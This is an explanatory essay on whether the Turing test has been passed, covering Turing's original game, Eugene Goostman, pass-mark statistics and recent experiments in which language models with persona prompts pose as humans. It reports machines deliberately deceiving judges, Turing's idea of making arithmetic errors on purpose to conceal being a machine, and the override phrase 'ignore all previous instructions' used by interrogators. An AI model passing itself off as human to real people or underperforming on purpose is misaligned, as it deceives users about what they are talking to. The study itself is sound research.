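# Has the Turing Test Been Passed, and Does It Matter?

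## The Turing test and the dispute over whether it is settled

The Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950, is a conversation game in which a machine tries to pass for a human. Informed people now disagree about whether any machine has passed it. Rao (2026), in *AI has passed the Turing test*, wrote in the news magazine The Week that two AI systems had. Two months later, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, called such claims premature after running their own experiment with GPT-4 Turbo, by then an old model. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, grants that AI has sort of passed but holds that the result "hardly matters".

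Some of the dispute is about evidence, but much of it is about what the test is. Turing's own text leaves more room for that disagreement than its fame suggests.

### The game of 1950

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with the question "Can machines think?" An answer would need definitions of "machine" and "think". If those definitions had to follow ordinary usage, he reasoned, an opinion poll could settle the matter, and he found that absurd. So he replaced the question with one about how well a machine would do at a parlour game.

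A man, a woman, and an interrogator play the original game. The interrogator sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and must say which is the man and which is the woman after questioning both. The man tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly. If asked about his hair, for example, he may describe strands nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and Turing thought she would probably do best by telling the truth. She can say that she is the real woman, but so can the man. Both type their answers, ideally on a teleprinter, so that the interrogator can't identify them by voice.

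Turing then let a machine take the man's part. Would the interrogator go wrong as often as before? That question replaced "Can machines think?".

The typing also keeps the contest to matters of intellect. Turing did not want to penalise a machine for lacking human skin, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The interrogator could still raise almost any subject. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, which the player declines ("I never could write poetry"), and a chess problem, which the player solves in fifteen seconds. Another asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. After half a minute the player replies 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. Turing did not comment on the error there, but later in the paper he explained that a machine in this game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because perfect sums would reveal that it was a machine.

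Turing conceded that the game might be unfair to machines. A machine might do something that deserved to be called thinking and still lose because what it did was unlike what a man does. Turing called this objection "a very strong one" and answered only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine did play well. In an introduction to a 2004 reprint of Turing's paper, the philosopher Jack Copeland concluded that Turing cannot have meant the game as a definition of thinking, since a machine could think without succeeding at the game, even though success may be enough to show thinking.

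### The radio version of 1952

Turing changed the rules two years later in *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952), a BBC radio discussion with Braithwaite, the mathematician Max Newman and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. A jury replaced the single interrogator and faced one player, sometimes a machine and sometimes a man. Each jury had to judge "quite a number of times", and the machine would pass if it fooled a "considerable proportion" of the jurors.

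In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot examines the script of a later broadcast in which Turing discussed the test. He told listeners that the jury could ask anything and that the machine could use "all sorts of tricks" to seem more human. He again declined to define thinking, and he expected it to take "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. In 1950 he had written that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making a correct identification after five minutes. The two forecasts look inconsistent only if they concern the same contest, and a five-minute chat is a much easier one for the machine.

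Researchers still use both formats. In a three-party test, the interrogator, or judge, talks to one human and one machine and must say which is the human. In a two-party test, the interrogator talks to a single party and must say whether it is a human or a machine. Researchers call the parties being questioned witnesses, a word Turing used. The win rate in a three-party test is the share of games in which the interrogator picks the machine as the human. The pass mark is the score at which an experimenter declares that the machine has passed.

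### What Turing left open

Anyone who runs the game has to supply rules that Turing did not. He didn't specify how many interrogators or games there should be. He also set no time limit, as Temtsin and colleagues point out, because the five minutes are part of his forecast. He described the interrogator's skill only as "average", and added in 1952 that the jurors should not be experts on machines. In 1950 he gave no fixed pass mark, but compared the machine's success with the man's success at passing for a woman.

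Turing's paper also varies the players in the game. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, counted four pairings: a man against a woman, a machine against a woman, a machine against another machine, and a machine against a man. A reader may wonder whether the machine is supposed to imitate a woman or just a person. Copeland thought a person more likely, partly because Turing spoke in 1952 of a machine that pretends to be "a man".

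The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport argues in *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026) that there is no single Turing test, only a family of Turing-like tests, some closer to the original rules than others. He would rather ask whether a system has consistently passed many such tests before many judges.

### An experiment or a thought experiment

Scholars also disagree about what kind of proposal Turing was making. Temtsin and colleagues read his paper as a plan for an experiment. They argue that researchers should follow Turing's instructions where he gave them and apply normal scientific standards where he did not, and they complain that nobody before them had followed the instructions properly. The text gives them some support. Turing imagined a reader asking why nobody tries the experiment straight away, with a number of interrogators and a table of statistics. He replied that his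 question concerned "imaginable computers", not the ones then in operation. Near the end he wrote that really satisfactory support for his view would have to come from waiting until the end of the century and then "doing the experiment described".

Gonçalves reads the same pages as a thought experiment, an imagined case varied step by step to see where an idea leads. His model is a passage in which the physicist Ernst Mach imagines a stone falling to the ground from higher and higher starting points. It never seems likely that the stone would suddenly stop falling at some height, so the moon comes to look like a falling body too. The changing pairings would be a defect in a laboratory protocol, but an argument like Mach's depends on such variation. A man can imitate a woman well enough to fool an interrogator. A digital computer with enough storage and speed can imitate any other machine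 that moves between distinct states, a mathematical property Turing called universality. If imitation succeeds in those cases despite the physical differences, it is harder to say why it must fail when a machine imitates a person.

The case also rests on Turing's quarrels in 1949. The physicist Douglas Hartree insisted that computers could do only what their operators told them to do. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi dismissed chess, until then Turing's favourite test of machine intelligence, because its rules can be written down in full. Jefferson held that speech set humans apart from animals. He also mocked the mechanical tortoises that the physiologist Grey Walter had proposed, supposing that a real tortoise would soon find such a toy "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate". Gonçalves traces the game's design to these objections, arguing that Turing replaced chess with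 conversation because the critics thought chess too easy, and that he placed the genuine woman beside the impostor much as Jefferson had placed a real tortoise beside the toy. Robin Gandy, Turing's friend and former student, later described the paper as "propaganda" and remembered Turing reading it aloud to him with an occasional giggle.

This history explains well why the game is designed as it is. It is weaker evidence that Turing did not want anyone to play it, since he could have designed it to answer critics and still hoped to see it played. For Gonçalves, the "experiment" mainly stood for a change in the culture. Right after his numerical forecast, Turing predicted that by the century's end "the use of words and general educated opinion" would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. If that was the real forecast, how people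 talk is as much evidence of a pass as any score. Rapaport thinks the use of words has changed, but that educated opinion has not yet agreed that a machine has passed.

Gonçalves goes further and holds that a machine built or coached specially for the game does not qualify. He relies on a 1951 lecture in which Turing described arranging a machine's experiences to produce a structure fixed in advance, and called this "a gross form of cheating". In 2024 he concluded from this that nobody had ever seen a practical Turing test. A year later he wrote that recent language technology now enables machines to pass (Gonçalves 2025, *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*). Such a strict exclusion is hard to reconcile with the deliberate arithmetic mistakes Turing described in 1950 and the tricks he permitted in 1952, unless the machine has to learn its tricks. Turing hoped for a machine that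 learned as a child does, but he never quite made this a rule.

### ELIZA and the Loebner Prize

In 1966, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, the best-known early conversation program. In its most famous role, as a psychotherapist, it looked for keywords in what the user typed and replied from prepared patterns, often by turning the user's statement into a question. ELIZA learned nothing, but some users treated it as if it understood them. The tendency to credit simple programs with human qualities has since been called the "ELIZA effect".

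Because of this effect, a pass in any test that relies on human judges may reveal more about the judges than about the machine. Gonçalves points out that Turing foresaw this problem. In a 1948 report, Turing wrote that whether people regard something as intelligent depends as much on their "own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. Someone who has worked out the rules behind a machine's behaviour will be less inclined to see intelligence there, which may be one reason he wanted non-expert interrogators. Experts are prone to the opposite error, which later writers named the AI effect, where people stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Weizenbaum called ELIZA a "striking form of Turing's test", and Gonçalves blames him for turning a question about whether machines can learn language into one about how easily people can be fooled.

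From 1991 to 2019, chatbots competed before human judges in an annual contest called the Loebner Prize, established by the entrepreneur Hugh Loebner. Each year the best program earned a bronze medal and a few thousand dollars. A silver medal worth $25,000 and a gold worth $100,000 were reserved for programs that could pass versions of the Turing test. According to Temtsin and colleagues, conversations ranged from 5 to 25 minutes over the years, and no entrant met the standard for silver or gold. The first three winners were all versions of PC Therapist, a program in the tradition of ELIZA. AI researchers were mostly unimpressed. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, publicly urged Loebner in 1995 to "revoke his stupid prize". The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had chaired the prize committee, called the contest a "truncated, dumbed down version" of the test in his foreword to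 Epstein (2008), *Parsing the Turing Test*. A more neutral term is a restricted test, one that limits time, topics or the judges' skill. In an unrestricted test, skilled judges may ask anything they like for as long as they like.

### Language models and prompts

The present dispute centres on large language models, which are programs that learn to predict text. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers so that it better predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous quantity of human writing. Developers then train the model further to answer questions and hold a conversation, usually in the manner of a helpful assistant. To produce a reply, the model computes how likely each possible next fragment is, selects one, adds it to the text so far and repeats. Unlike ELIZA, whose replies Weizenbaum wrote in advance, a language model learns to produce its own, and in this respect it is closer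 to the learning machine that Turing had in mind.

A prompt is the text a person gives the model, including any instructions about how to behave. The most important kind for a Turing test is the persona prompt, which sets the human character the model should play and how it should write. Temtsin and colleagues quote one from an earlier experiment, with instructions to be "young and kind of sassy" and "pretty bad at math". They suspect that a character like this lowers the interrogator's expectations, so that a weak or evasive answer no longer looks suspicious. Either way, the test evaluates a model together with its prompt, and the same model may do well with one prompt and badly with another.

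The claim that AI has passed the Turing test therefore doesn't specify which rules a machine passed under, who chose them, or, if the result is obvious, to whom it is obvious and from what experience. Rapaport is as unimpressed by a pass as Marcus is, and considers it irrelevant to the social and moral problems that arise when people take a model's output at face value. The remaining questions are what, if anything, depends on the verdict, and what depends on a machine's ability to pass for a person in ordinary life.

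## How the rules and the pass mark decide the result

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, tested LLaMa-3.1, a language model from Meta. It won 26 per cent of its games when it was given a short instruction to seem human and the interrogators were university students. It won 65 per cent when it was given a persona prompt and the interrogators came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Whether LLaMa passed depends on which of these games counts as the Turing test and what score counts as a pass.

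### The settings

A three-party test is usually harder for the machine than a two-party test, because the interrogator can put the same question to both witnesses and compare the answers instead of relying on a general idea of how people talk. Shah, Warwick and colleagues ran both formats side by side at Bletchley Park in 2012, using five-minute games and the chatbots of the day (*Fundamental Artificial Intelligence*). Judges failed to identify the machine in 7 of 30 two-party tests (23 per cent) and 8 of 60 three-party tests (13 per cent). This is thin evidence, since two of the seven two-party failures were verdicts of "unsure", and without them the rate drops to 17 per cent. However, the interrogator in a three-party test has to divide the time between two witnesses. One judge exchanged seven messages with the machine and only three with the human, then decided that both were human.

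More time should help the interrogator, who can ask more questions and wait for a slip. When Jones and Bergen raised the limit from five minutes to fifteen, LLaMa's win rate with a persona prompt fell from 65 to 56 per cent among online participants, and ELIZA's fell from 27 to 17. The drop for LLaMa is small enough that it could be chance. Temtsin and colleagues set no limit, and their interrogators took about 14 minutes on average to tell human from machine. Interrogators were not significantly more accurate in longer games, but this is weak evidence about time limits because people who spot the machine quickly also stop quickly. Temtsin and colleagues also point out that a fixed limit gives the machine an advantage because it can use up the time with long replies. These results don't show what would happen in tests that last for hours and use expert judges.

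The choice of judges matters a good deal. All six machine witnesses in the five-minute games of 2026 scored lower with students than with online participants, by between 6 and 21 percentage points. Jones and Bergen suggest that the student judges had an advantage because the human witnesses were students at the same university, so the judges had more in common with them and could ask about current slang or places to eat on campus. The evidence is less clear on whether knowing about AI helps judges. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) found that judges who said they knew more about language models were more accurate, and that accuracy rose with the number of games played. Their 2026 experiments showed no consistent effect of either. If such knowledge does help, Turing's preference for non-expert judges makes the test easier for the machine.

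In a three-party test, the machine's score also depends on the human witness. A person who is dull, evasive or joking makes the machine look better. Some of the unpaid volunteers in Jones and Bergen's 2023 study pretended to be machines. *Can machines think?* (Warwick and Shah, 2015) describes a 2014 event where the organisers told the hidden humans to be themselves but not to reveal their identity or personal information, which removed an obvious way to be convincing. The woman in Turing's game, by contrast, does her best to help the interrogator. Coaching the human could lower the machine's score. Jones and Bergen wonder whether people would have matched the best model if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

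Limits on what the interrogator may ask generally favour the machine. Shah (2016), in *The Turing test is more than mere theatre*, recalls that a program deceived judges 50 per cent of the time in the first Loebner contest, in 1991, which restricted the questions. But removing such limits helps only if interrogators use the freedom to ask harder questions. In the five-minute games of 2026, 61 per cent included small talk and only 12 per cent included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators did best when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, a common trick for making a language model drop its role. Jones and Bergen caution that the people who used these tricks may have been better interrogators. If the tricks do work, a rule against them would raise the machine's score.

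Turing said nothing about rewards. The students in 2026 received course credit and the online participants received money, but Jones and Bergen leave open whether higher stakes would make people more discerning. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, paid players according to the result in a variant where one player impersonates a specific person whom the interrogator knows. In their games between people, a correct guess earned the interrogator and the real person $5 each, while a wrong one earned the impersonator $10. They also set the topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and disqualified players who asked unrelated personal questions. Rewards would probably lower the scores of weak machines most. Interrogators who don't care will guess, which moves any three-party score towards 50 per cent and so raises the score of a machine that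 would otherwise do badly.

The persona prompt made the largest difference in the 2026 experiments. It raised the overall win rate of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 from 36 to 73 per cent, and LLaMa's from 38 to 56. Even without a persona, the prompt included recent news, the fact that the model was in a Turing test, and an instruction to convince the interrogator it was human. In 2023, Jones and Bergen found that GPT-4's success rate ranged from 6 to 50 per cent depending on the prompt, although the lowest figure comes from only 18 games. A small change to the best prompt, asking for fewer spelling mistakes, lowered its success rate from 50 to 35 per cent.

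One could object that a model needing this much instruction has not passed on its own. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions, ELIZA included, and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model, making the prompt unnecessary. That is a good answer to the charge of cheating, but GPT-4.5 without a persona still did not beat ELIZA by a statistically significant margin.

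### The 70 per cent prediction and Eugene Goostman

Four pass marks are in use for the three-party test:

- Interrogators are right no more than 70 per cent of the time.
- The machine's win rate is not significantly below 50 per cent, meaning that chance could easily explain any shortfall.
- The machine's win rate is at least 50 per cent.
- Interrogators are wrong as often as they are when a man imitates a woman.

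The 70 per cent figure comes from Turing's 1950 forecast, which he introduced as one of his "own beliefs". He did not write that a machine which plays that well has passed. His criterion, the comparison with the man-and-woman game, contains no percentage. In his introduction to the paper, Copeland therefore treats that game as part of the scoring.

If interrogators correctly identify a machine seven times in ten, they can usually tell it from a person. The confusion over the pass mark is understandable, though, because in the radio version the machine had to fool a "considerable proportion" of jurors, which sounds more like 30 per cent than like parity with a human impostor.

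The best-known case of Turing's forecast being used as a pass mark is Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that played a 13-year-old boy from Odessa. In June 2014 it took part in a contest at the Royal Society in London. The University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) announced that it was the first program to pass the Turing test. Under the rule given in the announcement, a program had to be mistaken for a human more than 30 per cent of the time in five-minute conversations, and Goostman was reported to have convinced 33 per cent of 30 judges. Warwick and Shah, who organised the contest, quote the forecast in their paper and then restate it, "to put this more simply", as a condition for passing.

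Goostman's 33 per cent was 10 judges out of 30. Nine would have been exactly 30 per cent, not above it, so the pass depended on a single judge. The score sheet let judges answer "unsure" or mark both witnesses as human, and the organisers counted any verdict that failed to identify Goostman as the machine towards its score. If the judges had been forced to choose between the two witnesses, the score might have been different.

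The character also helped. Vladimir Veselov, one of the developers, said a boy of that age could claim to know anything, but nobody would be surprised if he didn't know everything. When one judge asked how heavy he was, Goostman replied that his grandfather had taught him not to disclose such things, and asked where the judge was from. That judge did not identify him as a machine. Temtsin and colleagues think the persona prompts of later language models use the same device.

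If 30 per cent is the pass mark, the program that deceived half its judges in 1991 had already passed. The University of Reading anticipated this objection and insisted that a true Turing test leaves the conversation unrestricted. The claim to be first therefore depended on combining this strict rule about the conversation with a lenient pass mark.

### The man-and-woman benchmark

Turing's own criterion is attractive because, unlike the percentages, it compares one impostor with another. A human witness only has to be honest, while the machine has to deceive, so expecting it to do as well as a real person may be asking too much. A man pretending to be a woman has a task more like the machine's.

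The drawback is that finding the pass mark requires a second experiment. Temtsin and colleagues ran one with 37 games in which a man imitated a woman, and interrogators were wrong in 21 of them, or 57 per cent. With so few games, the true rate could plausibly lie between 41 and 72 per cent, and the result does not differ significantly from chance. Temtsin and colleagues therefore say that there is no reason to prefer this benchmark to 50 per cent on their statistics alone, but they recommend it because it is closer to what Turing described. The pass mark could also turn out to be low. If the men had been poor mimics and fooled only one interrogator in five, a machine could have passed with a win rate of 20 per cent.

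### What 50 per cent means

In a three-party test the interrogator must pick one witness as the human, so the machine's win rate and the human's always add up to 100 per cent. If nothing in the conversations separates the two, swapping them would make no difference, so each must win 50 per cent of the time. This is true whether the interrogator is trusting or suspicious, because they have to choose one of the witnesses either way.

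A win rate of 50 per cent shows that the interrogators as a group did no better than chance, but not that each of them was guessing. The same score could arise if half of them always spotted the machine and the other half always mistook it for the human. A score well above 50 per cent is stranger, because it means that people noticed a difference and drew the wrong conclusion from it. Jones and Bergen concede that in one sense such a machine has failed a test of indistinguishability. They reply that real people also vary in how human they seem, so one person could regularly beat another in the same contest.

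None of this applies to the two-party test, where the interrogator judges each witness alone. This test produces two separate figures, the share of machines and the share of people that interrogators call human. If machines and people are indistinguishable, the two figures will be equal, but they could be equal at 80 per cent with trusting interrogators or at 30 per cent with suspicious ones. If interrogators call every witness human, every machine scores 100 per cent.

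Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, reported that interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time and real people to be human 67 per cent of the time. These figures come from different games, so they need not add up to 100. Interrogators took GPT-4 for a machine the other 46 per cent of the time, and people for machines the other 33 per cent. The 13-point gap between GPT-4 and people was statistically significant. With equal numbers of each, these interrogators would have been right 56.5 per cent of the time (the average of 46 and 67), which is slightly better than guessing.

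Jones and Bergen nevertheless concluded that GPT-4 had passed, because 54 per cent was not significantly different from 50. Their title claims more than these numbers support. Interrogators may not have been able to label GPT-4 reliably, but on average they judged it to be human less often than they did real people. In the published version, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) qualified the claim of a pass with the words "on some interpretations". They also added an experiment in which students judged the newer GPT-4o to be human 77 per cent of the time and real people 71 per cent. GPT-4o therefore matched the human rate, which GPT-4 had not.

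### The problem of proving no difference

A win rate "not significantly below 50 per cent" is easiest to achieve in a small experiment, so an experimenter who wanted a pass could get one by stopping early. A machine that wins 3 games out of 10 passes, because a fair coin gives three heads or fewer in ten tosses about 17 per cent of the time, and the result is therefore compatible with chance. If it wins 30 games out of 100, it fails despite having the same win rate, because a fair coin would almost never give so few heads in 100 tosses.

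The published results include milder cases. Among online participants, LLaMa without a persona won 33 of 70 games, or 47 per cent. That counts as a pass because it is not significantly below 50 per cent, but with so few games its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 59 per cent. GPT-4.5 without a persona passed in the same way with only 42 per cent. Both models scored significantly below 50 per cent with students.

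A machine can also score 50 per cent by accident if the interrogators guess. Jones and Bergen guard against both problems by including ELIZA. If interrogators were guessing, or if there were too few games to detect a difference, ELIZA's score would also be statistically indistinguishable from 50 per cent. But it was significantly lower with both groups, which shows that interrogators were paying some attention and that the experiment could detect a large difference.

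ELIZA scored more than 20 points below 50 per cent, and detecting a gap that large doesn't show that the experiment would have detected one of five points. Jones and Bergen acknowledged in 2024 that a critic can always ask for a more challenging baseline. ELIZA is also an odd baseline because some interrogators judged it human precisely for being unlike a modern AI system, with one remarking that an AI would not be so rude.

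A more demanding method is the equivalence test, which medical researchers use to show that two treatments work about equally well. The experimenter decides beforehand how close to 50 per cent is close enough, then runs enough games for the whole margin of error to fit inside that range. Another option is to require a win rate significantly above 50 per cent, which avoids having to prove that there is no difference. Jones and Bergen tested this too, although they know of nobody who has made it a condition for passing. In the five-minute games, GPT-4.5 with a persona met it in both groups, and LLaMa with a persona met it only among online participants.

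### Four scores under four pass marks

The table applies the four pass marks to win rates that Jones and Bergen published in 2026. The figures for ELIZA and for LLaMa without a persona come from online participants only, while the other two combine online participants and students. The last column uses the 21 wrong identifications in 37 games that Temtsin and colleagues observed, so a machine needs a win rate of at least 56.8 per cent to pass.

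| Witness | Win rate | Interrogators right no more than 70% of the time | Not significantly below 50% | At least 50% | Wrong as often as in the man-and-woman game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | 27.4% | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| LLaMa without a persona | 47.1% | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| LLaMa with a persona | 56% | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

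Some of these verdicts are very close. ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966, won 20 of 73 games and would have passed the 70 per cent mark with two more wins. LLaMa with a persona won 139 of 247 games, two short of the man-and-woman mark.

That last comparison is weak in any case, because the benchmark comes from a different population. Temtsin and colleagues recruited people at a university in New Zealand, who played in person and without a time limit. Nobody knows how often the American students or the online participants would have mistaken a man for a woman in five minutes. Combining these two groups also hides a difference between them. LLaMa with a persona won 45 per cent of its games with students, which is below 50, and 65 per cent with online participants, which meets all four pass marks.

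The choice of pass mark therefore decides the result for LLaMa, but not for GPT-4.5 with a persona, which passes at every mark, or for GPT-4 Turbo, which fails at every mark. GPT-4 Turbo fooled only one interrogator in 37 when Temtsin and colleagues tested it. Explaining the gap between the GPT-4.5 and GPT-4 Turbo results requires looking at the models, the prompts and the other settings.

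## What the controlled experiments found

GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent of its games when Jones and Bergen gave it a persona prompt, while GPT-4 Turbo won 3 per cent when Temtsin and colleagues tested it. OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025, so model improvements may account for part of the gap. But the studies also used very different prompts, and their interrogators worked under different conditions.

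### Five-minute and fifteen-minute games

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people on Prolific. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as witness. Interrogators saw both conversations side by side, sent the first message in each, and had to wait for a reply before writing again. After five minutes, or sooner if they wished, they chose the witness they thought was human and gave a reason. The two groups played 1,023 games. A typical conversation contained eight messages, so most interrogators saw only about four replies from each witness.

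Every interrogator talked to GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 (released in July 2024), both with a persona prompt, to one of those two models without it, and to either ELIZA or GPT-4o (released in May 2024). With the prompt, the model had to play an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games and internet culture, use some slang, leave out full stops at the end of sentences, keep most replies under five words and not try very hard to seem human. Jones and Bergen chose this prompt after trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study. Their software delayed each reply to imitate the time a person takes to read and type.

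| Machine | Win rate, online participants | Win rate, students | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 76% | 69% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with a persona | 65% | 45% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without a persona | 47% | 26% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 27% | 18% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 25% | 17% | 21% |

Without a persona, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa did about equally well. The persona added 37 percentage points to GPT-4.5's win rate and 18 to LLaMa's, so GPT-4.5's advantage came from playing the persona better. A more capable model does not necessarily seem more human. GPT-4o, which Jones and Bergen tested only without a persona, did slightly worse than ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966.

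Jones and Bergen then ran a third experiment with fifteen-minute games, which interrogators could not end early. It involved 205 people from Prolific and 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 (August 2025) with the same persona. GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games, LLaMa 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent. The difference between GPT-5's score and 50 per cent was only just statistically significant.

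Temtsin and colleagues point out that nobody can tell whether GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4.5 because of the model or the extra time. They also suggest that the machines' lead might shrink further in longer games, which is possible, but after fifteen minutes interrogators still chose the machine more often than the person.

### Experiments in which interrogators identified the machine

Temtsin and colleagues ran their games in person at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. The interrogator sat in one room with a separate laptop for each witness, and the human witness sat in another. Nobody played more than once. In games that included a machine, the researchers excluded people from the computer science and philosophy departments, because Turing had not wanted experts. Everyone practised on a dummy chatbot first, and there was no time limit.

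Interrogators identified GPT-4 Turbo in 36 of 37 games, but they identified the man in only 16 of the 37 man-and-woman games. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two results, but the abstract and the statistical analysis agree on this version.) The man-and-woman games took 24 minutes on average, ten minutes longer than the games with a machine. People from the same university could therefore be fooled by an impostor under the same conditions, but GPT-4 Turbo, with the prompt it had, was easy to spot.

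The prompt probably had a lot to do with this result. It described a student at the university, and its instructions were to make frequent grammatical errors but use formal language, which is an odd way for a student to chat. Another instruction was to pause before each answer, but a language model can't control when its reply is sent, so this works only if the chat software adds the delay. Temtsin and colleagues checked that candidate chatbots would deny being a bot, state a gender and stay in character for ten questions. They then chose GPT-4 Turbo over GPT-4 because it was cheaper.

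Jones and Bergen, by contrast, looked for the combination of model and prompt that worked best, then tested it on new participants. If the question is whether a machine can pass, a success with a carefully chosen prompt counts for more than a failure with a lightly tested one, though some readers may find this selection unfair. The Canterbury result is better evidence that telling a language model to act human is not enough for it to pass.

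A smaller experiment supports the Canterbury result. Restrepo Echavarría's *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test* (2025) reported ten games of about seven minutes each, played over WhatsApp. Interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 (March 2023) in nine of them. According to Temtsin and colleagues, the paper concluded that the model had a 0.98 per cent probability of passing. That figure is actually the probability of being right in exactly nine of ten games by tossing a coin. The result suggests that interrogators were not guessing, but with only ten games, their true accuracy could plausibly have been anywhere from 60 to 98 per cent.

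In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) put the same model through two versions of the test. They used Llama 3.2 1B (September 2024), which is hundreds of times smaller than the LLaMa model in the 2026 experiments. In the simple version, participants chatted with one witness for two minutes and received a fixed payment. In the enhanced version, they had five minutes with a human and a machine, had to pass a short quiz on the instructions, and earned a bonus if they correctly identified which was which.

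When the model had no instructions to act human, 68 per cent of interrogators identified it in the simple version and 93 per cent in the enhanced one. With those instructions, the figures fell to 44 and 71 per cent. The prompt therefore lowered accuracy by 22 to 24 points, and the enhanced version raised it by 25 to 27. Neither effect seems to depend much on the other.

Every witness in the simple version was a machine, although participants did not know this, so it did not measure how often the same people would have mistaken a human for a machine. Some of the improvement in the enhanced version may have come from the three-party format, which stops people from calling every witness human.

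The largest experiment by far was an online game that the Israeli company AI21 Labs ran in 2023. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) reported that more than 1.5 million people played it in the first month. Each player chatted with one partner for two minutes, in messages of up to 100 characters. The bots ran on several models, including GPT-4 and AI21's own Jurassic-2, and had various invented personalities. Players correctly judged whether their partner was a bot or a person in 68 per cent of games overall, 60 per cent when the partner was a bot and 73 per cent when it was a person.

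Players took real people for human 73 per cent of the time and bots for human 40 per cent of the time. That is a wide gap for a two-minute chat, although Jannai and colleagues describe the players' 60 per cent success rate at spotting bots as not much better than chance. The gap would probably have been wider if some players had not pretended to be bots for fun.

### Longer games and better-informed judges

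The obvious objection to the 2026 results is that the games lasted only fifteen minutes and the interrogators were ordinary people. Jones and Bergen leave expert judges and games of an hour or more to future work. Several other studies come close to meeting one of these conditions, but none combines them.

Segersven and Henttonen (*Cultural Competence in Context*, 2026) ran a three-party test in Finnish in May 2026, with games lasting between 30 and 100 minutes. They expected the machine, ChatGPT 5.2 (December 2025), to fail because models are trained on much less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. In 36 games, judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times.

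This is the nearest of these experiments to an hour-long test, but its judges saw fewer replies than interrogators did in the fifteen-minute games. The judge typed a question, received one written answer from each witness, and chose between them before asking another. Judges asked about five questions on average, and had to answer someone else's questions in the same session. The sample is also small, so with undecided games excluded, the judges' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 68 per cent.

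Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and asked it to write a suitable persona prompt for itself. It described a casual Finn aged 18 to 35 who hesitates, forgets details and is sometimes evasive. This partly answers the complaint that a clever experimenter does the work for the machine. But their software also told the model how long the human's answer was, so that it could write one of similar length. This removed an obvious clue, but gave the machine information that an impostor would not normally have. They say they don't know how much this affected the outcome.

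Judges might also do better if they knew the person the machine was imitating. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system that imitated one of the paper's authors, using ten years of that author's private messages. Twenty friends and colleagues chatted with the system and the real author for up to ten minutes. They picked the real author in 13 of 20 rounds. That is not significantly better than chance, but with so few rounds, only a very large advantage for the judges would have been statistically significant. In ten more rounds, the system competed against a friend impersonating the author, and judges preferred the system in seven.

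*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) put 17 people, 13 of them from computing and digital technology, into chat rooms with 19 AI agents. Each room held four participants, who talked for three minutes and then said which of the others were human. The agents ran on small, freely available models released between September 2024 and August 2025. The people were 72 per cent accurate, compared with 47 per cent for the AI agents.

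The 72 per cent is hard to interpret. Di Maio and colleagues write that an answer counted as correct only if it named every human in the room and nobody else, which a random guess would achieve one time in eight. Yet half of the participants whom people labelled human were machines, which does not fit with nearly three quarters of the answers being perfect. If the figure is instead the share of individual labels that were right, it is less impressive, because a judge whose "human" labels are wrong half the time gets no more labels right than someone who calls everybody a machine.

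The agents were easy to spot in any case, because they sent far more messages than the people did and wrote messages more than three times as long. The people's messages averaged about five words.

One study did use experts, but they read transcripts instead of asking questions. *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two experts judged counselling sessions in which the therapist was either a person or one of two Google models from 2025. They labelled 57 per cent of one model's transcripts as AI, 60 per cent of the other's, and 51 per cent of the human therapists'. The differences were not statistically significant, and the two experts hardly agreed with each other. The study shows that experts cannot always recognise a machine from a transcript, but it is much weaker evidence of how well they would do if they could choose the questions.

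### What interrogators asked, and what worked

Interrogators in the five-minute games most often made small talk. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half the games. In 19 per cent of games they asked directly whether the witness was human, and in 13 per cent they tested whether the witness knew about its surroundings, such as the weather or the layout of the chat window.

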